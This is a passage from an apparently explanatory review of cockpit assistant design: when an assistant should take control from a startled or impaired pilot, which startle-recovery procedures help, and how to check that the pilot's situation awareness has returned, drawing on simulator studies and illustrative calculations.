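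The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks, so the software could look up the current workload and project it five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper limit, the system chose the task whose removal would reduce it most. When the score fell below a lower limit, the system chose a task to give back to the pilot. The pilots also wore a heart monitor and an eye tracker followed their gaze, but neither device controlled the automation.

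In two of the four ten-minute sessions, transfers were voluntary. A switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided. In the other two sessions, transfers were forced. The system moved tasks back and forth by itself, and the pilot could not start or cancel a transfer. Each kind of transfer was used once with a sparse display that showed only the switches and once with a detailed display that added a panel with the workload estimate, the two limits and some settings. Every pilot did all four combinations, in varying order.

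The table shows the average published results for each kind of transfer and display. The first three rows show situation awareness, measured by asking pilots questions while the simulation was paused.

| Measure | Forced | Voluntary | Sparse display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
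| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Radio task (0 to 100) | 44 | 69 | 55 | 59 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.6 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 |

The pilots' comprehension and radio work were clearly better when they decided on the transfers. Radio work was perhaps worse with forced transfers because these could interrupt a pilot halfway through retuning the radio. Forced transfers had a small advantage in perception. The kind of transfer made no significant difference to overall workload, so having to answer the system's suggestions did not measurably burden these pilots.

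Vogl and colleagues report the strength of each effect as η² (eta squared), a number between 0 and 1. Scores vary for many reasons, including that some pilots are simply better than others. The version of η² used here sets aside those steady differences between pilots, along with the effects of the other conditions, and gives the share of the remaining variation that goes with the factor in question. With 24 pilots, it works out as

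η² = F ÷ (F + 23),

where F compares the variation that goes with the factor to the variation left over. For the effect of voluntary transfer on all the awareness measures combined, F was 31.75, so η² was 31.75 ÷ 54.75 ≈ 0.58. Most of that effect came from comprehension, which had an η² of 0.63 by itself.

η² depends on both the size and the consistency of a difference, so a value of 0.58 does not mean that pilots understood 58 percent more. In the task with the lights, for example, average scores with the two displays differed by only about 2 points out of 100, but η² was above 0.4 because the difference was so consistent.

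The combined measure of trust favoured voluntary transfer (η² = 0.34), but this mostly reflects where the pilots looked. Their questionnaire ratings of the system barely changed. The only individual measure that differed significantly was the share of looking time pilots gave to the fuel task while the system was managing it, which was 26 percent with forced transfers and 13 percent with voluntary ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as mistrust, but it could also have been sensible, because the automation was designed to score only about 80 percent on that task and the pilots could not take it back.

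### A contradiction over the displays

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the detailed display increased workload (η² = 0.35) and that the sparse one improved comprehension and projection. They recommend sparse displays for normal operations, with details available on request.

Of the findings about the displays, only the one on comprehension matches the published averages. In those averages, pilots with the detailed display multitasked more efficiently and scored more than twice as high on projection, while their own ratings of workload hardly changed. A sign error may explain the mismatch. The researchers reversed the multitasking scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, but later seem to have read the higher numbers under the sparse display as greater efficiency. The displays probably did affect the pilots, but the experiment is poor evidence that detail is harmful. The findings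 on voluntary transfer do match the averages.

### How far the result carries over

None of the pilots in the experiment were startled or incapacitated. They were rested, knew what a red switch meant and had practised responding to it. A pilot who has just been struck by lightning might not look at the switch. The experiment therefore shows that asking helps pilots who are alert, but not whether it would work in an emergency.

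The forced transfers also restricted the pilot more than an emergency takeover needs to. They removed both the pilot's consent and the ability to cancel, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. An assistant that took over without asking, but let the pilot cancel with a button, might do less damage to comprehension and trust. It would also transfer one important task once, instead of moving several tasks back and forth over ten minutes.

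Some of the gain in comprehension may come from the questions themselves. One question was which tasks the system had automated at any point in the previous round, and pilots who had operated the switches themselves had an advantage in remembering. The difference still matters in an emergency, because a pilot who does not know what the assistant is controlling may fight it or leave something undone. A forced takeover would probably cause some of the same confusion in an awake pilot, and the assistant would need to correct it.

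Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision or a loss of control, with a clear justification and a fast way for the pilot to regain control. This is a reasonable design judgement, but their study did not test it.

### When the pilot does not answer

The main argument for forced transfer is that it still works when the pilot does not respond. Vogl and colleagues attribute it to Casner and Schooler, who in 2014 described forced transfers as a possible safety net when a pilot is incapacitated or slow to respond. Airline crews already use similar reasoning when they suspect that a colleague who fails to answer two messages is incapacitated.

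A calculation shows how much the expected harm depends on what the assistant does when it gets no answer. Suppose that an impaired pilot would accept a takeover 40 percent of the time, refuse it 10 percent of the time and say nothing the other 50 percent. A pilot who is coping would accept 10 percent of the time, refuse 80 percent and miss the question 10 percent. As in the example for the takeover threshold, the probability that the pilot is impaired is 0.10, the harm from a needless takeover is 1 and the harm from a missed one is 20. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the time spent waiting.

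| What the assistant does | Harm from needless takeovers | Harm from missed takeovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes over | 0 | 0.1 × 20 = 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Takes over only if the pilot accepts | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Takes over at once | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Takes over unless the pilot refuses | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.20 | 0.38 |

Waiting for the pilot's consent does worse than taking over at once, because it leaves every impaired pilot who doesn't respond in control. Letting the pilot veto the takeover does best, because it protects those pilots and still lets most competent ones keep flying.

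The veto's advantage over taking over at once depends on impaired pilots rarely refusing. If more than 36 percent of them refused, taking over at once would be better. A pilot with subtle incapacitation, who can talk but denies that anything is wrong, might well refuse. The advantage also shrinks if pilots can easily undo a takeover. If an effective cancel button reduced the harm from a needless takeover to 0.3, the total harm would be 0.27 for taking over at once and 0.25 for the veto, and even a small harm from waiting could make taking over at once better.

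### Three designs after the lightning strike

The delays can be compared using the dive that the startled pilot begins ten seconds after the strike, at double the original descent rate. The assistant decides that a takeover is justified as soon as the dive begins, at 1,383 feet and with 46 seconds of time margin left. The aircraft then loses 23 feet per second until the assistant has control.

| Design | Wait | Height when the assistant gains control | Time margin left |
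|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, then explains | None | 1,383 feet | 46 seconds |
| Proposes, and the pilot accepts promptly | 3 seconds | 1,313 feet | 43 seconds |
| Acts unless vetoed within 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 1,267 feet | 41 seconds |
| Acts unless vetoed within 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 1,150 feet | 36 seconds |
| Proposes, and the pilot accepts late | 21 seconds | 893 feet | 25 seconds |

In Thackray and Touchstone's 1983 experiment, people took about three seconds to make their first response after a simulated radar failure. The late answer comes 31 seconds after the strike, at the top of Woodhead's range for recovery from a burst of noise. If the pilot never answers, an assistant that can only propose actions will let all the available time run out.

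The assistant might ask first by displaying "Let assistant fly?" and waiting for the pilot to press a button. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (2026), Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues tested this approach in simulated strike missions in a Rafale fighter. An assistant recommended taking over the altitude and heading, and the pilot could accept or reject. In a preliminary study, average mission performance was 64 percent without help, 81 percent with an autopilot that pilots switched on themselves, and 89 percent with the assistant's recommendations. Pilots also rated their workload lowest with the recommendations.

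These results are encouraging for planned missions, but practice may explain part of the improvement. The study lists its sessions as unaided, autopilot, recommendations, then the same three again, so the recommendations apparently came last in each round. It also had no sessions in which the assistant took over without asking. Paul and colleagues' design may let the assistant bypass the pilot when there is too little time for a human to decide.

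The assistant could announce that it will take over, count down, and proceed unless the pilot stops it. *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a countdown with four experienced pilots in an Airbus A330 simulation. In the scenario, each pilot was alone during cruise because a colleague had been incapacitated, and the oil in one engine became too hot. The assistant worked through the engine shutdown checklist, giving the pilot 5 to 10 seconds to interrupt before each action.

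The pilots found the countdown too short. They wanted to arrange a descent and talk to air traffic control before shutting down an engine, and they worried that the assistant might move the wrong switch. But a longer countdown could distract them. One pilot said, "you're drawn to monitoring that to the expense of almost everything else". The delays were based on estimates the pilots gave during the design work, so even experts had misjudged how much time they would need. If a pilot intervened, the whole system switched off, leaving the pilot with a partly completed checklist.

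These are four people's opinions about a non-urgent situation, and Saunders and colleagues did not measure whether the countdown prevented errors. The situation after the lightning strike is simpler in one respect, because the pilot only has to judge whether the assistant should hold the aircraft on its approach, not whether it has picked the right switch. But a startled pilot may be unable to judge even that in 5 seconds. In that case, a countdown mainly gives a chance to object to a pilot who is coping, and it would be wrong to treat silence as informed consent.

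**Acting, then explaining.** The assistant would steady the descent immediately and then tell the pilot what it had done. This saves the most height but gives the pilot no warning, and the change could be a second surprise. As a partial remedy for pilots who were out of their seats when the assistant acted, Saunders and colleagues let them call up a list of its actions and when each happened. One of the four suggested training pilots to check the main flight display for automatic actions as soon as they returned. A pilot who is in the seat but startled may have missed just as much.

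An assistant could choose between the last two designs according to the time margin. Suppose it has to keep 30 seconds in reserve and a pilot needs at least 3 seconds to object (both figures are illustrative). It could then offer the pilot a veto whenever the margin was at least 33 seconds, which means above 1,070 feet in the dive and above 685 feet in the original, steady descent. Below those heights, the assistant would act first and explain afterwards.

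The pilot could agree to such a rule before the flight, as in the contracts of the Cognitive Cockpit project. The pilot would then be calm and have time to think when consenting. That consent would mean less in a situation that neither the pilot nor the designers had foreseen.

### The German task-sharing display

The DARWIN project has tried both asking the pilot for consent and transferring tasks automatically, using airline-type tasks. In June and July 2025, DLR (2025) tested a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator. The display lists current tasks and shows whether the pilot or an assistance system should do each one. It can reassign tasks based on the pilot's performance, and the pilot can also reassign them manually.

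In the version with less automation, the pilot had to agree to each change in the allocation, and the display offered several options when the pilot faced a decision. In the version with more automation, changes took effect without confirmation, and the display recommended a single solution that the pilot could accept or reject. Pilots went through four flight situations with and without the display. The researchers recorded their eye movements, task decisions, workload and situation awareness, and asked for their opinions.

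DLR reported only that initial results showed the display could support work in a single-pilot cockpit, without giving figures or saying which version worked better. As of April 2026, CORDIS's list of public project documents included a plan for validating the digital co-pilot but no report on this study's results. According to CORDIS, laboratory tests of an earlier demonstrator had shown that tasks could move between pilots and automation, but that also leaves open whether the assistant should ask the pilot before taking over.

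Even detailed results might not isolate the effect of asking, because the two versions also differed in how many solutions they offered. If pilots did better with the second version, they might have benefited from automatic transfers or from having fewer options to read.

### What the display should show at a transfer

With either design, the pilot has to learn quickly that control has moved. An earlier review by Vogl and colleagues recommends clearly signalling when and why control moves. The alarm on Air France 447 signalled when the autopilot disconnected, but not why.

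After the lightning strike, a suitable message might be:

- Assistant flying
- Holding approach path, 700 feet per minute
- Autopilot failed after lightning strike
- Press red button to take control

This covers who is flying, what the aircraft is doing, why control moved and how to get it back. It leaves out the probability that the pilot is impaired and the threshold for taking over. The detailed panel in the Army experiment included that kind of information about the automation's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a brief message about the aircraft would help or distract.

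The message also has to make clear who acts next. In the engine-shutdown trial, one pilot watched a timer run out and waited for the assistant to act before realising that the next step was the pilot's own. A countdown labelled "Assistant takes control in 5" would be harder to misread than a number next to a checklist item.

Speech can reach a pilot who is not looking at the display, but it can also mask a call from air traffic control. For this reason, the four pilots objected to a voice that read out checklist steps. They preferred tones and wanted speech only for important events. A takeover is important enough to justify a few words, such as "assistant flying", after a distinctive tone. Saunders and colleagues also suggest combining visual cues with physical ones, such as throttle levers that move when the assistant changes the power, but their study did not establish which combination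 works best.

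## Helping the pilot recover while the assistant flies

Once the assistant is holding the aircraft steady, the pilot still has to recover from the startle by calming their body, looking at the instruments, working out what happened and then deciding what to do. The order matters because stress takes up working memory and makes it harder to direct attention deliberately. *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) explains that a stressed pilot therefore struggles to "reframe", or replace a mistaken idea of the situation with one that fits. *Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) adds that failing to reframe may increase the stress, so a pilot can get stuck.

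Airlines already teach decision procedures for emergencies, but these begin with a diagnosis, which a startled pilot may be unable to make. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* describes a research project, completed in 2018, on whether training could help. Landman and colleagues report that pilots rated the project's procedure 8.3 out of 10. However, pilots in the simulator exercise were asked to carry out the procedure properly, so the exercise did not show whether they made better decisions.

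### The cost of a memorised procedure

Landman and colleagues tested decisions directly, using a procedure of their own called COOL:

1. Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice any force on the controls.
2. Observe: call out the pitch, speed, bank angle, altitude and vertical speed, and anything unusual that the aircraft is doing.
3. Outline: consider what does and does not make sense, then name the problem or at least describe the aircraft's behaviour.
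4. Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

Twenty-four airline pilots each flew alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Twelve learned COOL and practised it on several failures, while the other 12 practised the same failures without it. All then faced a flap that stuck on one side, cargo that slid towards the tail on take-off, a bird strike that set off a false stall warning, and an airspeed reading that drifted away from the true speed. The researchers calculated each pilot's percentage of appropriate responses.

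| Average result | COOL group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions | 60% | 34% |
| Anxiety (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Mental effort (0 to 150) | 64 | 53 |

The pilots who used COOL made significantly better decisions but flew significantly worse in the first moments. The differences in anxiety and effort could be due to chance.

COOL seems to have improved pilots' decisions but not their diagnosis. Nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved, but five of 11 COOL pilots flew the rest of the circuit higher for safety, compared with one of 11 in the other group. One pilot without COOL selected full flaps for landing and lost control. Pilots seem able to prepare for trouble without knowing its cause, which would help after a lightning strike with unexplained electrical faults. COOL's first step did not appear to calm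 anyone, although the COOL pilots may have been more anxious because experimenters were monitoring what they said.

The drawback was clearest after the cargo shift, when the nose pitched up violently. The pilots had agreed beforehand that recovering the aircraft came before COOL. Voice recordings survived for eight of the COOL pilots who let the nose rise too far. Five of these eight still began calling out readings before they had recovered, one of them while the aircraft was stalling.

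Calling out readings too early does not fully explain the COOL pilots' poorer performance. When the flap stuck, four of the 12 COOL pilots let the aircraft bank more than 40°, and none of the other pilots did. Recordings survived for only two of those four, and neither pilot had started the callouts before recovering.

The same research group then simplified the procedure to ABC, which stands for aviate, breathe, check. It puts flying first and does not require pilots to read the instruments aloud. Piras and colleagues tested it with 25 airline pilots, using the stuck flap and the cargo shift. After the cargo shift, pilots rated ABC more useful than an earlier group rated COOL, at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 5.2. The ratings did not differ significantly for the stuck flap. The comparison is loose because the earlier group used a five-point scale.

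ABC had no significant effect on stress, effort or whether pilots avoided full flaps, the only decision the researchers checked. They did not report a score for immediate flying, so it is unclear whether putting "aviate" first removes the drawback.

### Why pilots skip the procedure

A startled pilot also has to remember to use the procedure. Since 2017, a major European airline has taught its crews one called the Reset Method. Crews are taught to use it after they have the flight path under control and before they try to identify the failure. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 239 of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots, using questions developed from ten interviews.

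Of the 217 pilots who had been startled or surprised in real flights, 85 (39 percent) had used the method, though not all of them used every step.

| Step | Share of the 85 users |
|---|---|
| Announce a reset | 22% |
| Press back into the seat, to avoid fixating on one thing | 40% |
| Take slow breaths from the abdomen | 68% |
| Tense and relax the shoulders and arms | 40% |
| Check how the other crew member is coping | 71% |

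The 39 percent figure probably understates how often pilots use the method when they know it. Fifty-six of the pilots who had not used it said they were unfamiliar with it, in some cases because the event happened before the airline introduced it. Without those 56, the share rises to 53 percent.

Seventy-one of the 85 users found the method moderately or very useful. They reported the most improvement in their stress and the least in their heart rate. These findings rely on volunteers' memories, and about a third of them were instructors, who may view the method more favourably. Two of the four researchers also worked for the airline.

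The most common specific reason for not using the method, after unfamiliarity, was that the situation required urgent action. Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox", in which the method is hardest to apply in the situations where it would help most. Pilots expected the method to be hardest to use in an upset, when the aircraft has pitched or rolled far outside normal flight, and 10 percent thought using it then would be impossible. Pilots expected it to be easiest to use after a lightning strike, but the question did not include losing the autopilot.

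Many pilots have no such training. *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations* reports that 96 percent of 234 helicopter pilots had experienced a serious startle or surprise, but only 38 percent had specific training for one.

A pilot flying alone cannot check on a colleague, which was the step that pilots used most. Vlaskamp and colleagues suggest that an automated system could help by monitoring the pilot's physical reactions in real time.

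### Light, vibration and highlighted instruments

Duchevet and colleagues designed FOCUS, an assistant for a startled pilot, to prompt some of these steps so that the pilot does not have to remember them. Green light around the screens and in the cockpit brightens when the pilot should breathe in and dims when they should breathe out, in 10-second cycles. A wristband vibrates once a second to imitate a calm heartbeat. Duchevet and colleagues cite studies in which slow breathing reduced stress and a simulated slow heartbeat reduced anxiety.

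FOCUS also directs the pilot's attention. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze, and software keeps an awareness score for each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude. The score falls while the pilot looks elsewhere, and it falls at a rate that depends on how important the parameter is and how quickly it is changing. A "caution" box appears around the reading when the score drops below a certain level, and a more prominent "warning" box follows if the score keeps falling. The box disappears when the pilot glances at the reading.

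Duchevet and colleagues do not give the formula, but a simple version would be

S = 100 − w × v × t,

where w is the parameter's importance, v is its rate of change compared with normal, and t is the number of seconds since the pilot last looked. Suppose that altitude has an importance of 2, the caution box appears at a score of 60 and the warning box at 30 (illustrative figures). In the running example, the pilot normally descends at 700 feet a minute, so v is 1. The caution would appear after 20 seconds and the warning after 35. If the startled pilot doubled the descent rate, v would be 2, and the boxes would appear after 10 and 17.5 seconds.

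In both cases, the aircraft would have descended 233 feet between the pilot's last glance and the caution, because v multiplied by t measures how much the reading has changed. However, the score never falls for a reading that has stopped changing, even if the cause is a frozen airspeed indicator, so a working version of the formula would need a minimum value for v.

Duchevet and colleagues gave the five pilots 20 minutes of training, then tried FOCUS in the simulated lightning strike described earlier. Three of the pilots also flew a take-off in which the cargo shifted. FOCUS had no working startle detector, so an experimenter took its place.

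Pilots found the attention cues useful, especially after the autopilot failed, and rated them 3.85 out of 5 on average. One said, "I missed the speed change", and was glad of the prompt to look. Another thought they would have checked the same readings anyway, but that the cues had saved time.

The breathing light was less successful because the pilots were busy flying by hand and dealing with failures. One pilot noticed it only during the last cycle. None of the pilots noticed the vibrating wristband during the exercise, although they had all felt it in training. The wristband's subtlety could be an advantage, since it didn't distract anyone, but the trial did not establish whether it calmed them. None of the pilots found the heart-rate display useful.

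The attention cues also caused confusion. The eye tracker repeatedly missed glances at the heading and at the indicator that shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the approach path. Red boxes stayed around these readings while pilots were looking at them. Other boxes marked instruments the pilots really had neglected, and pilots did not know where to look first.

Even a more accurate tracker could cause this problem. If it registered 95 percent of glances and the pilot looked once at each of six highlighted readings, the chance that at least one box would wrongly remain is

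1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent.

A second glance would usually clear the box, unless the tracker worked poorly in that part of the screen, as it did in the trial. If the display showed only the most important box, the pilot would at least know where to look first.

The pilots welcomed FOCUS overall but were unsure whether it limited the effects of startle and surprise. The trial doesn't show whether it did, because nobody flew the same emergencies without FOCUS.

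*Digital Assistant in Aviation*, a 2025 review by members of the same research team, describes more mixed results for FETA, an assistant that says "check speed", for example, when a pilot has not looked at the speed for an unusually long time. With FETA, five pilots in an A320 simulator looked more at the instruments it monitored. Their workload and speed errors increased slightly in easy landings, while their heading accuracy and situation awareness tended to improve in harder ones. Other researchers later reduced unnecessary alerts by also checking the flight data to see whether the neglect mattered.

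FOCUS was part of HAIKU, a European project on AI assistants for aviation. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* reports that the project had completed a first round of tests by February 2024, but gives no results for the startle assistant. The 2025 review still describes only the trial with five pilots and lists automatic startle detection as future work. The detector built by Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues may eventually provide that detection.

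### Adapting the guidance to the pilot

The FOCUS pilots had little attention to spare, so an assistant might help more if it adjusted how much information it gave. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that does this for pilots preparing an aircraft for flight. A headset shines near-infrared light into the scalp to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Software uses the measurements to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

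A language model then chooses the form and amount of guidance. An overloaded pilot gets only essential information, mostly through visual cues such as a ghostly hand pointing to the next switch. An underloaded pilot gets more detail, in several forms.

Eight licensed pilots worked through part of a preflight checklist in a virtual Black Hawk helicopter. Each did so under three conditions: with a paper checklist, with guidance in randomly chosen forms, and with adaptive guidance. An alarm sounded after errors in all three.

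With adaptive guidance, the odds that working memory was in the optimal state were about twice as high as with paper and four times as high as with random guidance. Attention did not change significantly. Perception was better with adaptive guidance than with paper, but best with random guidance. Wen and colleagues found that the language model had trouble telling attention problems from perception problems, which may explain why it did not help more with either.

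The pilots also made more mistakes with adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues report that the error rate with paper was about 64 percent of the rate with guidance, and they suspect that the guidance made pilots complacent. Their abstract states that pilots finished faster with AdaptiveCoPilot, and the 2025 review repeats this, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment did not involve flying or startle, but it suggests that pilots don't necessarily perform better when a classifier rates their mental state as better.

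In a larger study, DLR (2025) tested AIR-DA, a digital assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator. The tests took place in September and October 2025 as part of a European project called JARVIS. AIR-DA listened to radio calls and helped pilots follow air traffic control instructions during taxi and take-off, supported their decisions in cruise, and helped them prepare for landing.

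Each pilot went through three situations with and without AIR-DA, so the study could give a better comparison than the FOCUS trial did. The researchers recorded gaze, decisions, workload, situation awareness and trust. DLR was still evaluating the data in November 2025, and CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* gives no results either. Neither DLR nor CORDIS mentions startling the pilots, so the results may apply more to everyday assistance than to recovery.

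### Recovery with the assistant in control

None of these studies tested recovery support while an assistant was flying the aircraft. The pilots who used COOL, ABC and FOCUS had to fly by hand, and the AdaptiveCoPilot pilots were preparing an aircraft for flight. The DARWIN flights described by DLR came closer because the AI co-pilot took over some tasks, but the pilots were only acting drowsy, so they had nothing to recover from.

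Recovery techniques will probably work better if an assistant flies while the pilot uses them. COOL impaired pilots' immediate flying, but the assistant would be doing that flying. Pilots using FOCUS had trouble following the breathing light because they were busy with the aircraft. The Reset Method requires the flight path to be under control first, and an assistant could control it for a pilot who is alone. The assistant might also reduce the pilot's urge to act quickly, which underlies the startle paradox.

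The assistant would also give the pilot time to recover. Suppose, for illustration, that recovery after the lightning strike takes a minute: 20 seconds for two slow breaths, 10 seconds to look at the instruments, 20 seconds to make sense of the event and 10 seconds to decide. The table starts when the pilot doubles the descent rate at 1,383 feet, and assumes that the assistant, if there is one, takes control at once.

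| Stage completed | Dive continues | Assistant holds the normal descent | Assistant levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathe | 917 feet | 1,150 feet | 1,383 feet |
| Look | 683 feet | 1,033 feet | 1,383 feet |
| Make sense | 217 feet | 800 feet | 1,383 feet |
| Decide | On the ground | 683 feet | 1,383 feet |

If the dive continued, the time margin would run out after 46 seconds, while the pilot was still trying to understand the event. If the assistant held the normal descent, the pilot would finish with 33 seconds left. Levelling off would remove the immediate deadline, which matters because nobody can predict how long surprise will last. But it would also take the aircraft off its approach, giving the pilot another change to understand, and it would require working engines and controls.

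Flying by hand can help a pilot understand a problem. After the cargo shift, Piras and colleagues saw pilots try small pitch inputs to learn how the aircraft now responded. In the COOL experiment, one pilot confirmed that the airspeed reading was wrong by slowing down and finding that the aircraft did not stall. A pilot whose assistant is flying can't discover these things through the controls, so the assistant would have to report them, for example by displaying "Nose-down control is weak". The takeover itself could also cause confusion, as forced transfers seem to have done in the US Army experiment.

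The attention cues would need to change as well. FOCUS highlights readings that a pilot needs for flying, such as speed and altitude. When the assistant is flying, the cues may be more useful if they first direct the pilot to whatever explains the event, such as a message about an electrical fault.

Researchers could test the combination by startling four groups of pilots in a simulator. Pilots in two groups would fly by hand, while an assistant would fly for the other two. One group in each pair would get recovery prompts. If COOL's drawback comes from having to fly and follow a procedure at the same time, the prompts should improve decisions in both pairs but interfere with flying only when the pilot has the controls.

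## Measuring whether the pilot's awareness has returned

Before the assistant gives control back, it needs evidence that the pilot has regained all three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. Comprehension is the hardest to observe. The copilots of Air France 447 called out the loss of their speed readings after about ten seconds, so they might have passed a test of perception alone, but they never understood that the aircraft was stalling.

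The assistant could use five kinds of evidence. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Level it bears on | Time needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's own word | All three, as the pilot judges them | 1 to 2 seconds | A confused pilot may feel sure |
| Correct answers to questions | Any level, depending on the question | About 8 seconds per question | The pilot may guess, or read the answer off a display |
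| Glances at the right instruments | Mostly perception | A few seconds | The pilot may look without understanding |
| A calmer body | None directly | Seconds to minutes | A pilot can be calm and wrong, or tense and right |
| Sensible control inputs | Perception and some comprehension | 10 seconds or more | Smooth air may require no inputs, and a different input may be better |

### The pilot's own word

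A pilot can answer "Are you ready?" almost at once, but the answer mainly shows how confident the pilot feels. Researchers have a more formal version, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). People rate how much attention the situation demands (D), how much they can supply (S) and how well they understand it (U). *Situation Awareness Discrimination Based on Physiological Features for High-Stress Flight Tasks* (2024) gives the formula as

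score = U − (D − S).

A pilot who rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 6 would score 7, even if that understanding was completely wrong.

A pilot's report of their own awareness is more useful when it is negative. A pilot who says "I don't know what's happening" is probably right, and the assistant should keep flying. "I'm fine" is much weaker evidence, because a pilot with subtle incapacitation may also say it.

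### Questions in a frozen simulation

The standard way to test awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the pilot what was going on. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's records. Vogl and colleagues used SAGAT to compare voluntary and forced transfers.

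Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, wrote questions for each of the three levels. Their 31 participants, seven of whom had flying experience, did a computer exercise that simulates flight deck work. A perception question might be whether a certain fuel pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on all the pumps connected to it. A projection question might be whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

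At each pause, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level. They averaged 4.87 out of 6, or 81 percent. Since guessing gives 50 percent, someone who knew 62 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would have done equally well.

Many studies test other measures of awareness against SAGAT scores, so any weakness in SAGAT affects those results too. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) reviewed how well the scores predict performance. Among 41 pilots handling simulated emergencies, the correlation was 0.41, so SAGAT scores accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in performance. Several other studies, mostly small, found no significant relationship.

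De Winter and colleagues also describe problems with the method itself. People forget details while answering. In one driving experiment, they lost information during the 14 seconds they took to report where the other cars were. SAGAT also misses knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. And blanking the screens makes the test one of memory, although a pilot has little need to memorise an altitude that is always on display.

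Nobody could use SAGAT in flight, because the aircraft keeps moving. At 5 seconds per question, 18 questions would take 90 seconds, and the aircraft in the running example would descend 1,050 feet in that time. Blanking the instruments would also remove the information the pilot needs to recover.

### A spoken check on the approach

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) is a better model for use in flight. The experimenter asks questions while the task continues and the displays stay on. Response time is part of the measurement, since someone who is following the situation knows the answer or where to find it.

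*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* lists Endsley's requirements for good SAGAT questions. The questions should be clear, relevant and objective, and it should be easy to tell whether an answer is right. These requirements would also suit a spoken check. Suppose the assistant has held the normal descent since the lightning strike and starts asking questions after 30 seconds, at 1,150 feet.

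| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | "What are our height and descent rate?" | About 1,150 feet, descending at 700 feet a minute |
| Comprehension | "If you take the controls, what will hold the descent?" | The pilot, by hand, because the autopilot has failed |
| Projection | "Where will we be in 30 seconds?" | About 350 feet lower, still on the approach path |

If each question and answer took 8 seconds, the check would last 24 seconds and the aircraft would lose 280 feet. It would then be at 870 feet, with 49 seconds of margin left.

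The comprehension question asks about the controls so that the pilot has to work out the consequence of the failure. If the assistant asked what had failed, the pilot could read "Autopilot failed after lightning strike" off the display without thinking about what it meant. The question also avoids asking for a complete diagnosis, because the assistant may not have one either and could mark a correct answer as wrong if it has misjudged the failure.

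Yes-or-no questions would be quicker, but a pilot who guessed all three answers would pass one time in eight. With difficult questions, too many alert pilots would fail. If they had an 81 percent chance of getting each question right, like the participants in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, and the answers were independent, only 53 percent would get all three right. With a 98 percent chance on each question, 94 percent would pass. The check should therefore cover basic facts that nearly every alert pilot would know.

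Asking also changes what the pilot knows. A question about height makes the pilot look at the altimeter, which helps recovery but hides that the pilot wasn't looking before. The assistant could ask about something else a few seconds later to see whether the pilot is now keeping up without prompts. This check is only an example, and researchers would have to test whether pilots who pass it fly better afterwards.

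### Where the pilot looks

An eye tracker can collect evidence continuously without interrupting the pilot. The awareness score in FOCUS falls as time passes without a glance at an instrument. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, instead compare the current reading with the one the pilot last looked at. Their measure, called awareness deviation, is

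A = 1 − e^(−d ÷ c),

where d is the difference between the two readings and c is a difference large enough to matter. A is zero just after a glance and approaches 1 as the reading changes. Their system speaks an alert, such as "altitude", if A stays above 0.6 for a few seconds.

For altitude, they set c at 200 feet, so A reaches 0.6 when the aircraft is 183 feet from the height the pilot last saw. In the normal descent of the running example, this takes about 16 seconds. With their 2-second delay, the alert would come 18 seconds after the pilot's last glance. If the descent rate doubled, it would come after 10 seconds.

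The first of these alerts might be unnecessary, because a pilot who knows the descent rate can estimate the new height without looking. Schwerd and Schulte recommend a longer delay for predictable changes. On final approach, an assistant could instead compare the current height with the height the pilot would expect, given the last glance and the planned descent.

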